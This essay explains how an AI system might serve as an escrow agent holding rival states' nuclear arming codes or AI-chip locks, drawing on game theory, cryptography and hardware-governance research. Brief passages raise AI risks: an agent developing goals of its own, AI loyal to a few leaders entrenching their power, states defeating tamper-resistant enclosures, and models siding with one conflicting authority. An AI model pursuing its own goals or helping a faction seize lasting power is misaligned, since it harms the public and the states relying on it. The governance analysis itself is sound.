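# AI as a neutral escrow agent for rival states' irreversible capabilities

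## Escrow between rival states and the problem it would solve

Escrow is an arrangement in which parties who do not trust one another hand something of value to a third party, who passes it on only when agreed conditions are met. Home buyers use it to avoid paying before the seller signs over the deed, and governments have used it to end a hostage crisis. People discussing artificial intelligence have raised a more ambitious version, which nobody has built. An AI system would act as the third party, and rival states would deposit with it the capabilities they most fear in each other's hands.

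The third party is the escrow agent, and a state that places something with it is a depositor. The deposits are irreversible capabilities, meaning abilities to do something that nobody can undo, such as launching a nuclear strike or releasing a technology that copies itself. The release condition is what the depositors have agreed must be true before the agent hands anything over.

Suppose two rival states, North and South, each lock 1,000 nuclear warheads in sealed stores and give the arming codes to an AI escrow agent. They might agree that either state gets its codes back if the other has attacked it with nuclear weapons. The agent can make two mistakes. It can return North's codes when South has not attacked (a wrongful release), which leaves an armed North facing a disarmed South. Or it can withhold them when South has attacked (a wrongful refusal), which leaves North without the means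 to retaliate. The main difference from bank escrow is that no refund can make up for either mistake.

### The Algiers Accords

Escrow between adversaries has a precedent. In January 1981 Iran held 52 Americans it had detained since November 1979, and the United States held billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. If either government released what it held first, the other might not reciprocate. Algeria, which both governments had asked to mediate, set out a way to resolve this in the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), better known as the Algiers Accords.

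The accords divided the third party's work. The Bank of England held the assets in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, which was the escrow agent and gave the Bank of England its instructions. Algeria's government judged whether the condition for releasing the assets had been met, by certifying that the 52 hostages had safely left Iran. On 20 January, the United States had the Iranian assets moved into the escrow account from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the overseas branches of American banks (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986).

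The steps after that had a fixed order. First, Algeria's central bank would tell all three governments once $7.955 billion had arrived, about $940 million of it in gold. Iran then had to ensure that the hostages left immediately. Once Algeria certified their departure, its central bank had to order payment of $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to pay off bank loans to Iran, and about $2.87 billion to Iran's central bank. The other $1.418 billion stayed in escrow against debts still in dispute. In LBC/IRN's *US hostages released* (1981), a radio recording of 21 January, two Bank of England officials in Algeria describe their joy at the hostages' release after 444 days.

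The agreement also let either government cancel on 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified that the hostages had left. If Iran cancelled, the money went back to the United States. If the United States cancelled, it got the money back only if the 72 hours ended without a certificate, and Iran would still be paid if the hostages left in that time. The United States therefore could not wait for Iran to start complying and then take back the deposit.

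For a later part of the deal, which had to last longer, the parties used further Iranian funds to set up a $1 billion security account to cover claims against Iran. Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. A Dutch depositary held the account, again for Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. An agreement between the contracting states, printed in the Dutch official treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1981), gave the banks that carried out the task immunity from jurisdiction, which put the depositary at least partly out of reach of national courts.

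North and South would find much of the Algiers deal hard to copy. Algeria had to confirm a single event, which happened within days, whereas the condition on the warheads might not arise for decades and then require a judgement within minutes. The accords sent disputes over whether someone had performed the deal to a nine-member tribunal that could award damages, which are a sensible remedy for misplaced money but less so for wrongly released arming codes. Under the exit clause, the deposit would have gone back to the United States if the deal had fallen through, and nobody would have been in more danger than before, but South fears the return of arming codes to North. A right to cancel on 72 hours' notice would also be a right to rearm on that notice, so the two states would have to agree on what "returning the deposit" could safely mean before either deposited anything.

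### The commitment problem

Rivals would accept these difficulties only if escrow gave them something that an ordinary treaty cannot. The argument that it would comes from the theory of why wars happen. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fight even though war is costly and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division of spoils it would produce. He found two explanations convincing. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and good reasons to lie about it. They also face commitment problems, in which a deal that both prefer to fighting fails because one side could not be held to it later.

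A small example shows how a commitment problem works. North and South divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Either side may go to war, and the winner of a war in the first period takes the whole prize in both periods. North would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second, because South is growing stronger. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1.

If North fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and South expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If North waits, it would expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war in the second period. South knows this, so it will concede only 0.1 then. Even if South gives up the entire first-period prize, North gets only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is less than 1.3, so North attacks.

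| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Best peace for North without a guarantee | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Guaranteed 70/30 split in both periods | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A 70/30 split that held in both periods would leave each side 0.1 better off than war. Both sides know this, they know each other's odds and costs exactly, and neither is unusually greedy. They miss the better outcome only because South cannot bind itself. In the second period, South would get 0.3 by honouring the split, 0.7 by fighting and 0.9 by dictating new terms. A guarantee would therefore have to withstand force as well as bad faith. Fearon also points out that the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

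The figure of 1.1 does lean on one assumption, which is Fearon's too, that the rising state makes the offers and so pockets everything that peace saves. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, that is, the amount left over once each side has what it could get by fighting. In symbols,

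*δM*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)],

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising and the declining state can secure by force, *B* is the total they have to divide, and *δ* discounts the future (here it is 1). South's value for war rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a shift of 0.2. The surplus is 2 − 1.8, also 0.2. The example thus sits exactly on Powell's line: if North could make the later offer, it would get 1.3 from peace and be indifferent. Lower its later chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.19 and it fights whoever makes the offers. Large, fast shifts are what break deals, and slow ones leave room for compensation.

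Fearon's example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power and what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

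Powell compares the missing guarantee to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will both prefer an arbitrator to a lawsuit if their chances are about the same, the arbitrator is cheaper, and the ruling binds. The same reasoning applies to prizes that can't be divided. North and South could draw lots for a territory, with odds that match their odds in a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

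An escrow agent cannot make South hand over 70 per cent of anything, but it might still solve the problem by stopping the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack on it. Suppose South's 1,000 warheads would tip the balance, and locking them up keeps North's later chance of winning at 0.7. North could then count on 0.6 in the second period without trusting anyone's promise, because it could get that much by going to war. South could make peace the better choice by adding a little over 0.7 in the first period. In this example, peace is possible as long as North's later chance stays above 0.4, so the deposit does not have to freeze the balance completely. Limiting the shift demands less of the agent than enforcing the split, but it works only if the deposited warheads are driving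 the shift, and only for as long as South cannot build a substitute.

Warheads raise a related difficulty, which Fearon explains with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often help in trade, but they don't help here because someone who has been killed cannot retaliate. If two states are dividing a prize of 1, with the same war costs as before, and whichever strikes first wins with probability 0.65, each needs at least 0.55 to hold its fire, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that states often face such a stark case, and he observes that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by shrinking the range of workable deals. Still,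 these advantages are the part of the problem that sealed stores address most directly, since the stores remove the option of striking first instead of threatening to punish it.

### AI as the missing enforcer

The idea that AI could end such traps for rising and declining powers comes from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. The 2026 argument built on his idea starts from Fearon and Powell and concerns what could supply the guarantee. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. States have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves, as when the American states gave a federal government control of their armed power, but rival great powers have never had an institution they would trust with enough force to bind them all. According to the argument, an AI system might be different because it could come with strong assurance that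 it will follow a given set of rules indefinitely. It could also receive and check military secrets without passing them on, which would ease Fearon's other problem. By his account, Japan could not show Russia its strength in 1904 without spoiling its war plans.

This enforcer controls weapons and can punish or prevent a breach by force, whereas an escrow agent only holds deposits and decides when to release them. The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* had earlier made a similar distinction between a central system that punishes defectors and one that only verifies whether commitments are sincere, and suggested that agents with unusual preferences might find the verifier easier to accept. If several parties of similar ability built the verifier together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it.

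Proponents of the enforcer argue that rivals with directly opposed goals can still reach a deal, because a weighted lottery is better than a destructive fight for everyone except those who value the other side's losses for their own sake. Nobody can yet predict an AI's conduct from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, but proponents suggest that rivals with very capable AI systems could train a successor together, inspect one another's weights or keep the weights in joint custody. They also expect leaders to trust the enforcer, because leaders will by then depend on AI systems to run armies and economies, and those systems will explain why the deal is worth taking.

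The weakest part of the argument is its claim that the AI will plausibly follow the rules, which no one has demonstrated for a system that holds weapons. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cautions that if advanced systems remain as messy and opaque as brains, even a much more capable overseer may struggle to read them. Researchers have spent years studying a nematode with 302 neurons and still mostly cannot explain its behaviour from its wiring. The overseer would probably have to judge sincerity in part from a system's history and small slips, and running it might take more resources than the deals it makes possible are worth.

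Proponents reply that the guarantee need not be certain. An agreement only has to be better than the alternative, which may be a pre-emptive war or being hopelessly outgunned within months. As a rough check, suppose that the 70/30 guarantee in the example holds into the second period with probability *q*, and that South concedes only 0.1 if it fails. North expects 0.7 + 0.7*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 1.3 from war once *q* is above five in six. South can lower that threshold by conceding more in the first period. If it gives up the whole first prize and the guarantee covers 0.4 in the second period, North's total is still 1.4 if the guarantee holds, and *q* only has to exceed two in three.

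This calculation favours the proponents, but it assumes a mild failure in which North gets a bad deal. If failure instead means a surprise strike on a disarmed North, an outcome North values at −10, North must be more than 99 per cent sure the agent will not fail before the deal beats war. If fighting today would be nuclear, war is worth far less than 1.3 and the required confidence falls again. "Better than the alternative" is the right test, but it may be easy or nearly impossible to pass, depending on what happens when the agent fails.

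Supporters also expect settlements to grow, because a small agreement that works makes the next one easier. Once an arrangement acceptable to everyone exists, they argue, each party would rather put its armed power permanently out of use than leave the balance open to a later challenge. An AI enforcer does not die and would have no outside rivals, so the result could be permanent. Permanence is attractive if the alternative is recurrent war, but it would also preserve the distribution of power that existed on the day of signing. In the example, South accepts 30 per cent because North was stronger at the start, and it would still be held to that share long after North had lost its advantage. Supporters acknowledge a darker version, in which AI systems loyal to a few leaders, and not to their countries, help those leaders divide the world among themselves and make the division last.

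Early readers' main objection was about timing. As the stakes rise, each side's fear of losing may become unbearable before any agreement is ready, leading one of them to attack. Anyone who expects AI to rescue coordination would have to show that it improves coordination faster than it raises the danger that one side takes everything. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon directly and raises a similar worry, that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

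Powell's condition gives the objection some force, because bargains break down when power shifts quickly, and people expect AI to make it shift faster. North has to decide in the first period, so a guarantee that becomes available in the second is no use to it. Proponents concede that rapid change makes commitment harder, but answer that it also raises the pressure to negotiate. It surely does, but North and South were both already eager for a deal in the example, so more pressure would not solve their problem. The reply works only if a trustworthy agent can be ready early, and the proponents say they do not know when that might be.

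An escrow agent might be ready sooner than an enforcer because its job is smaller, but North and South would have to settle many questions before giving it any codes. They would need to know whether locking up a code works when its owner may have kept a copy or can rebuild the weapon around a new one. They would have to agree on what evidence the agent would use to decide, perhaps within minutes, that an attack had taken place. Sooner or later they will read the same clause differently, and someone will have to say what treating them alike means in that case. South would want proof that the program in the vault is the one its engineers examined, and both states would want to know what would happen to 2,000 warheads if the program broke down or one of them stormed the building. They would also have to ask whether the agent might develop goals of its own, and how much power beyond keeping codes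 they could safely give it.

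## What can be deposited and how the lock works

A deposit restrains its owner only for the time it would take to regain the capability without the agent's consent. That time varies enormously with what the state deposits, and depositing some of the most feared capabilities would not restrain their owners at all.

### What binds its owner, and for how long

Physical objects make the best deposits because they can be in only one place. A warhead in a sealed store is not on a missile, so to arm one its owner has to break the seal, bring out an undeclared spare or build another warhead. Much the same is true of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A state that has deposited its stock needs reactors or enrichment plants to make more, and doing so is slow and hard to hide.

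Codes are much weaker deposits because they are trivial to copy and nobody can prove that they have destroyed the last copy. An arming code therefore restrains North only if the lock generated it without ever showing it to North, and only if removing the lock takes a long time. North employs the warhead's designers, who are the people best able to remove the lock. In the running example, the sealed stores therefore provide most of the restraint, and the codes add some delay for anyone who has already broken a seal.

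Depositing knowledge does not constrain a state, because the scientists who wrote its notes on making a pathogen will remember what they did after the agent has the notes. The weights of an AI model are more like a code, since anyone with access can copy the file. Depositing them constrains the state only if they have never left hardware that keeps them encrypted.

Computing power is harder to deposit. Advanced chips are physical objects that very few firms can make, so Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think a treaty could track new production. They expect control to fail first over existing chips. The research institute Epoch AI has located the facilities for only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to an owning company, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Epoch looked only for large sites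 and relied on public sources and satellite images, so inspectors with treaty rights would surely find more. Still, satellites can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 high-end chips, and the number of chips needed for a dangerous capability may fall. Even if South put all its declared data centres under lock, North would not know how much computing power South had left.

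Even a good deposit has to be judged against the rival's ability to respond. Suppose North breaks the deal and needs *n* days to rearm, South notices after *d* days, and South then needs *s* days to rearm. North will be armed alone for

*d* + *s* − *n* days.

If both need four days to rearm and South notices after one, North gets a one-day lead. If North has rehearsed and needs only one day, its lead is four days. If North has a hidden reserve, it needs no time to rearm and its lead is five days. An agent could help by returning South's codes as soon as North started to rearm, which would cut *s* to the time South needs to remount its warheads. But North and South agreed on release after a nuclear attack, so South would have to wait for the attack unless they added a second release condition for breaking into a store.

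### Deposits that states have considered

In 1997 Stansfield Turner, a retired admiral who had run the CIA, proposed "strategic escrow", a deposit that relied on delay alone. In *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie* he suggested that the United States take perhaps 1,000 warheads off their launchers, store them some distance away and invite Russia to send observers. The observers would count the warheads going in, track any that moved, carry out surprise inventories and check that no other warheads had replaced them on the launchers. Turner admitted that someone could in theory store elaborate fakes, but he expected new detection devices to deal with that.

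Turner's later proposals were more specific. In 1997 he had written that reassembling ready weapons would take days or weeks, but *A New Nuclear Triad* (1998) estimated three to four days. *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (Turner, 2001) set the distance at 300 miles or more. He wanted the delay to leave time for diplomacy after the observers raised the alarm.

Under Turner's plan for strategic escrow, observers could only count the warheads. The United States would keep the keys, and Turner thought the plan carried no risk because the country could take the warheads back whenever it liked. Despite its name, strategic escrow is quite different from the arrangement between North and South, because it has no third party, no release condition, and nobody who can refuse to return anything. An AI agent would add that power to refuse, which would remove the feature that made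 the plan easy for a cautious general to accept. Turner could also rely on thousands of other American warheads remaining ready to fire during the early steps, whereas North has nothing in reserve if all of its 1,000 are in storage.

The plan remained a proposal, but much of what made it appealing applies to any version of escrow. If keeping deposits at a distance and counting them already gives several days' warning, a lock should be judged by what it adds to that.

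The 1956 statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, lets the agency require a state under its safeguards to deposit surplus plutonium and similar material with it, to prevent stockpiling. The agency has never used this power. If it did, it would have to return the material promptly when the state wanted it for a permitted peaceful use. The arrangement resembles escrow in having a third party and a release condition, but release depends on what the state intends to do with the material, and the state can change its mind after getting it back. The clause also doesn't cover warheads.

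### Who deposits first

If North deposits its warheads on Monday and South's are due on Tuesday, South has a strong incentive to delay. Computer scientists have studied this problem as fair exchange. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) describes a swap between two parties over a network as fair if each ends up with the other's item or neither gets anything, even when one of them cheats.

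Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that two parties cannot sign a contract fairly by themselves. Roughly, this is because messages arrive one at a time. Each party starts without the other's signature and ends with it, so some message must be the first to give one of them everything it needs, and whoever receives that message can stop replying. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner extended the result to exchange in general in 1999. They showed that a method of fair exchange would also let computers reach agreement when one may crash and messages may take any length of time. Earlier work had proved that agreement under those conditions is impossible.

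Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when every message arrives within a known time, fair exchange is impossible unless there is an identified participant whom everyone trusts in advance. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* requires only that once party A has party B's signature, B will get A's with probability close to 1, but meeting this weaker standard still takes a trusted third party.

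The simplest solution is for the third party to collect both items before passing either on, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe for two strangers who want to reveal their identities at the same moment. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner found a way to involve the third party only when someone cheats or crashes. This works well for electronic cheques and airline tickets but poorly for arming codes, because a third party that steps in after the cheating cannot undo a nuclear strike. An escrow agent for irreversible capabilities therefore has to hold the deposits from the beginning.

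States can hand over warheads a few at a time, which is an advantage over signatures. If North and South take turns storing ten, a side that stops leaves the other only ten short. Turner meant to proceed this way, with each country answering the other's moves without a treaty. Moscow had answered Washington like this in 1991, nine days after Washington reduced the readiness of its tactical weapons. But Turner thought this informal method would no longer be adequate below about 1,000 warheads each, when the number remaining would start to matter, and North and South are already at that point.

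A neater solution comes from game theory, where Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a mediator that players can allow to act for them. The mediator cannot force anyone to join, but what it does for those who join can depend on who else has joined. Suppose North and South each get a payoff of 3 if both give up their warheads and 1 if both stay armed. If only one stays armed, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now add an agent with one rule: if only one state makes a deposit, return it at once.

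| North's choice | North's payoff if South gives up its warheads | North's payoff if South keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm, with no agent | 3 | 0 |
| Stay armed, with no agent | 4 | 1 |
| Deposit with the agent | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse to deposit | 1 | 1 |

Without the agent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. North and South each do better by staying armed whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1. With the agent, a state that deposits alone gets its warheads back, so it does no worse than if it had refused. If the other state deposits too, each gets 3 instead of 1. Neither state therefore has to trust the other in order to deposit. Both could still refuse, since neither gains by depositing alone, but they would have no good reason to.

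The argument for depositing relies on the agent returning a lone deposit "at once", though it tolerates a small risk of failure. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails to return a lone deposit before the other side exploits it. The lone depositor's expected payoff is then 1 − *p*, and the refusing state's is 1 + 3*p*. With *p* at 0.1, these are 0.9 and 1.3. North should then do the same as South if it is sure what South will do. If it is unsure, depositing is the better bet when South's chance of depositing is above *p*/[2(1 − *p*)], which is about 6 per cent here. At *p* = 0.5 the threshold is 50 per cent, and once *p* passes two-thirds North should keep its warheads whatever South does.

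The arrangement fails if one side keeps a hidden reserve. If South deposits 1,000 warheads and secretly keeps 50, the agent sees two deposits and returns neither, and North is back at the outcome of the original game where it gets 0. The mediator solves the problem of who goes first but does nothing to establish that the deposits are complete.

### Splitting the key

An AI that holds the only copy of North's code can wrongly release it or wrongly refuse to release it without anyone's help. North and South can reduce the AI's power by splitting the code into key shares.

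In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Two holders can combine their points to recover the line and the secret, but a single point fits lines of any slope. The arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so one share gives no hint about whether the secret is large or small.

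Take a clock with 11 hours, a secret of 7 and a slope of 5. The line is 7 + 5*x*, and the three shares are its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

- at 1, 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 on this clock;
- at 2, 7 + 10 = 17, which is 6;
- at 3, 7 + 15 = 22, which is 0.

Anyone with the first two shares can work out that the line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. Going back one step from 1 gives the secret, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. The other pairs give the same answer. Someone with only the first share learns nothing about the secret, because it could be 0 with a slope of 1, 1 with a slope of 0, 2 with a slope of 10, and so on through all 11 possibilities, each as likely as before. A real code would use a far larger clock, but the method is the same.

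The depositors can change what the AI is able to do by making all three shares necessary. They can use a curve that takes three points to determine, or choose three numbers that add up to the secret. For example, on the same 11-hour clock, 4, 9 and 5 add up to 18, which wraps around to the secret, 7.

| What the AI holds | Can it release the code alone? | Can it block release alone? | Who can release the code without it? |
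|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| One of three shares, all required | No | Yes | Nobody |
| One of three shares, any two suffice | No | No | The other two holders together |

Whether the bottom row is the safest option depends on who holds the other shares. Suppose North and South hold the other two shares of North's code. If release requires all three, South can attack North and then withhold its share, so North never gets its codes back in the one case where both states agreed it should. If any two are enough, North will offer its share after an attack, South will refuse, and the AI will have the deciding vote. As the table shows, the AI cannot block a release that North and South both want, but they will not both want one when they are at war, which is the situation the arrangement exists for.

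The AI could also cast that vote for South. Its share and South's would together reveal North's arming code, which is one more reason to keep the warheads themselves where South cannot reach them. Giving the third share to a neutral government instead of South would remove this danger, but then North and the neutral government could open the lock without the AI. Losing one holder would lock the warheads for good if all three shares were necessary, but not if two were enough.

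If North chose 7 as the code, it still knows the code after splitting it and handing out the shares. The lock would therefore have to generate the code in shares from the start, which cryptographers know how to do, and North would have to be unable to replace the lock. The mathematics is exact and has been settled for decades, but the physical security of the lock is uncertain.

### A lock on AI chips

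The most ambitious recent work on that problem concerns AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip and a small second computer, the guarantee processor. Everything going in or out of the chip must pass through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about what the chip has been doing, a form of attestation. It can also enforce a ruleset, for example by refusing to start a very large training run until several states have approved it.

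This deposit stays on its owner's premises. South would keep its chips and go on using them for ordinary work, giving up only the power to start certain computations on its own. An AI escrow agent could, in principle, give one of the required approvals.

The arrangement depends on who can change the chip's rules. The chip's owner could have that power alone, or a group of states could share it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts from a simple scheme in which each of a few major powers must sign every change. The manufacturer builds their public keys into the device so it can recognise their signatures. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip that hasn't received a new set shuts down. Expiry stops a state from quietly staying on old, looser rules, but it also lets any signatory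 blackmail the others by refusing to sign until they give way. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group of signatories, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

The extension also creates a loophole. A group of signatories could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and run them in some of their data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. One option is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, though the details still need research. Another is to require more signatures for an extension, but that makes blackmail possible again.

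Voting would avoid the need for unanimity. But if five of seven votes could change the rules, the other states could throttle the chips of any state with fewer than three votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. Choosing between a veto and voting involves the same tradeoff as choosing between requiring three shares and requiring two.

The enclosure is the harder engineering problem. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish an enclosure that shows signs of tampering from one that reacts to it. Visible damage is enough if inspectors visit regularly and a breach does no immediate harm. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that reacts, because the owner could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. Such an enclosure might have a fine conducting mesh in its walls.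 Drilling through the mesh would change an electrical reading, which would trigger a surge from a stored charge and burn out the chip. The owner would then need new chips to regain what it gave up.

If the tamper response works, it lengthens the rebuild time from the hours needed to open a box to the months or years needed to replace its contents. The same principle would be useful for warheads. But a false alarm would also destroy the deposit, which would worry an owner who did not fully trust the agent.

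Nobody has shown that such an enclosure can withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne found four devices for sale with the highest rating under the American standard for cryptographic hardware. They know of no public break of any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM model. They still think national attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. AI chips are harder to enclose than small security modules because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the coolant has to pass through the wall.

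The rest of the lock is not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. There is no working prototype of hardware that counts a chip's computations and resists tampering by its owner. Putting all enforcement in one guarantee processor makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Spreading thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip instead provides redundancy but leaves each switch exposed.

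Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEGs built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development, starting from the day a manufacturer begins work. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Devices fitted to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to detach. The methods available in the near term mostly give warning, which makes them much closer to Turner's observers than to a vault. For instance, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. The paper's methods are designed to detect violations, not to enforce compliance by themselves.

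It is tempting to treat warning as a poor substitute for a lock, but a lock that one side can open may be worse than none. Aarne and Petrie make the point with a small model. A working agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A state that breaks the agreement first, and would win an otherwise survivable race with probability *w*, can expect

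1.5 × 0.9 × *w*.

This is less than 1, so a breach is not worth attempting, as long as *w* is below about 0.74. If the chips only report what they are doing, the other state can respond as soon as it learns of the breach, and *w* stays near one half. If the chips enforce rules and one state secretly learns to unlock its own, the other state's chips stay locked, which could raise *w* well above 0.74.

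Aarne and Petrie conclude that monitoring would probably be the more stable of the two, except against breaches that do decisive harm before anyone can react. They think such breaches are unlikely for AI at present. A nuclear strike is that kind of breach, so the case for a real lock is much stronger for warheads than for chips. Neither lock is permanent. Petrie and colleagues note that any state able to make chips could gradually leave the agreement by making ordinary ones again. South could likewise build new warheads.

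One last limit would remain even with better hardware. A flexHEG chip cannot detect whether someone using it to search a computer system for weaknesses means to repair them or exploit them. The arming codes present the same problem with more at stake. A lock that needs two of three shares will open for any two valid ones, whether or not a bomb has fallen on North, so the agent has to find out whether one has before it adds its own share.

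## How the agent would decide whether to release

Suppose North reports that a nuclear weapon has exploded over one of its ports, blames South and asks the agent to release North's codes. The agent can either add its key share or withhold it. Before it can choose, someone must have worded the question it has to answer, someone must supply the evidence, and the two states must have agreed how certain the agent needs to be to release the codes.

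### Fixing the question in advance

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describe a "trusted capable model environment", in which an AI model acts as a third party that both sides trust. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its prompt (the written instructions), and the allowed inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business mishandles private data, and the business wants to keep its code secret. The model reads the code and can answer only yes or no. North and South could put the release condition in the prompt, allow sensor readings and statements from both governments as inputs, and permit only "release" or "withhold" as outputs.

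North and South would be unwise to leave the agent's instructions until the day of the decision. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studied what models do when two equal authorities give them conflicting instructions. In one scoring of the responses, one side's instructions dominated in 47 per cent, and the model refused in only 2 per cent. If North and South each sent their own version of the question, the agent would be far more likely to follow one version than to decline.

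Secure multi-party computation, an existing cryptographic method, lets parties compute an answer together without showing each other their data. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without saying how much they have. The method is provably secure, but somebody has to write the task as a circuit of elementary logical steps. North and South could use it to find out whether six of eight seismometers had recorded a shock above an agreed size. They could not write a circuit for "South has attacked North with nuclear weapons", which might depend on satellite images, intercepted messages and a disputed flight path. A model can process that kind of material, and diplomats can negotiate over its instructions because they are in ordinary language.

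The states give up proof and rely instead on guarantees that Shumailov and colleagues describe as heuristic. They think this is partly unavoidable, because nobody can map an imprecise sentence onto an exact mathematical function. They asked a small model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, to check whether colourings of 1,000 random networks gave linked points different colours, which a short program can do perfectly. The model was right 35 per cent of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was right in 83 per cent of cases, but it approved only 14 per cent of the valid ones.

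Newer models would probably do much better. Even this one more often wrote a correct program for the job, which suggests that an AI could help draft exact tests for the sensor readings. Engineers from both states could read those tests line by line, and the model would use its own judgement only for what the tests could not settle.

The model in such an environment also keeps no memory between uses. North might have to reveal what its satellites can see to prove an attack, and a model without memory cannot later pass that on to South or treat North worse because of an earlier quarrel. The test scenarios in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) place AI negotiators under similar conditions. The secure hardware releases the agreed terms and the confidential details together if the negotiators reach a deal, and erases their messages if they don't.

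An agent that forgets each request works well for a question that the parties ask once, such as whether a nuclear weapon exploded over a port this morning, but poorly for a long dispute. Suppose South accuses North in March of faking a sensor reading, North offers an explanation in April, and the same sensor indicates an attack in June. The agent would judge the June reading without knowing the sensor's history. North could also keep making requests without the earlier ones counting against it. If the agent wrongly grants 1 per cent of unfounded requests and its errors are independent, 100 such requests have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one release. The states could limit the number of requests and attach to each new one an agreed log of earlier requests that both could inspect.

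The hardware is only partly ready. Shumailov and colleagues note that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not guarantee that nothing is retained between uses, so operators would need burdensome workarounds such as cutting the power each time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a later design that runs generative models inside secure hardware and is meant to give several parties evidence of what was computed. Proving which model ran, however, is a separate problem.

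### Evidence from interested parties

The isolation that protects North's secrets also stops the agent from checking anything for itself. It has to rely on information from others, most of whom have a stake in its decision. North could fake an attack to get its codes back first, or South could jam North's sensors before launching a real one. Even reliable sensors may not be enough, because the release condition requires that South caused the explosion. Seismometers and satellites can show that a nuclear explosion took place, but one from a stolen weapon might look much the same in the first hour.

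A program that holds money cannot observe the world, so it depends on whoever reports to it. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites losses of more than $400 million in 2022 from 41 attacks that exploited this dependence.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide many examples of disputed conditions for releasing money. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether language models could use the rules of a bet on the site Polymarket to predict if people would later dispute the outcome. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports, changing facts and late confirmation, and much less from unclear wording.

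That inference is a little weak, since the models may just be bad at spotting unclear wording. One of the paper's examples is a market with over $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. Everyone could see what he wore, but they disagreed about whether it counted as a suit. Still, if the evidence itself is in dispute, a well-drafted clause will not be enough for the agent to decide.

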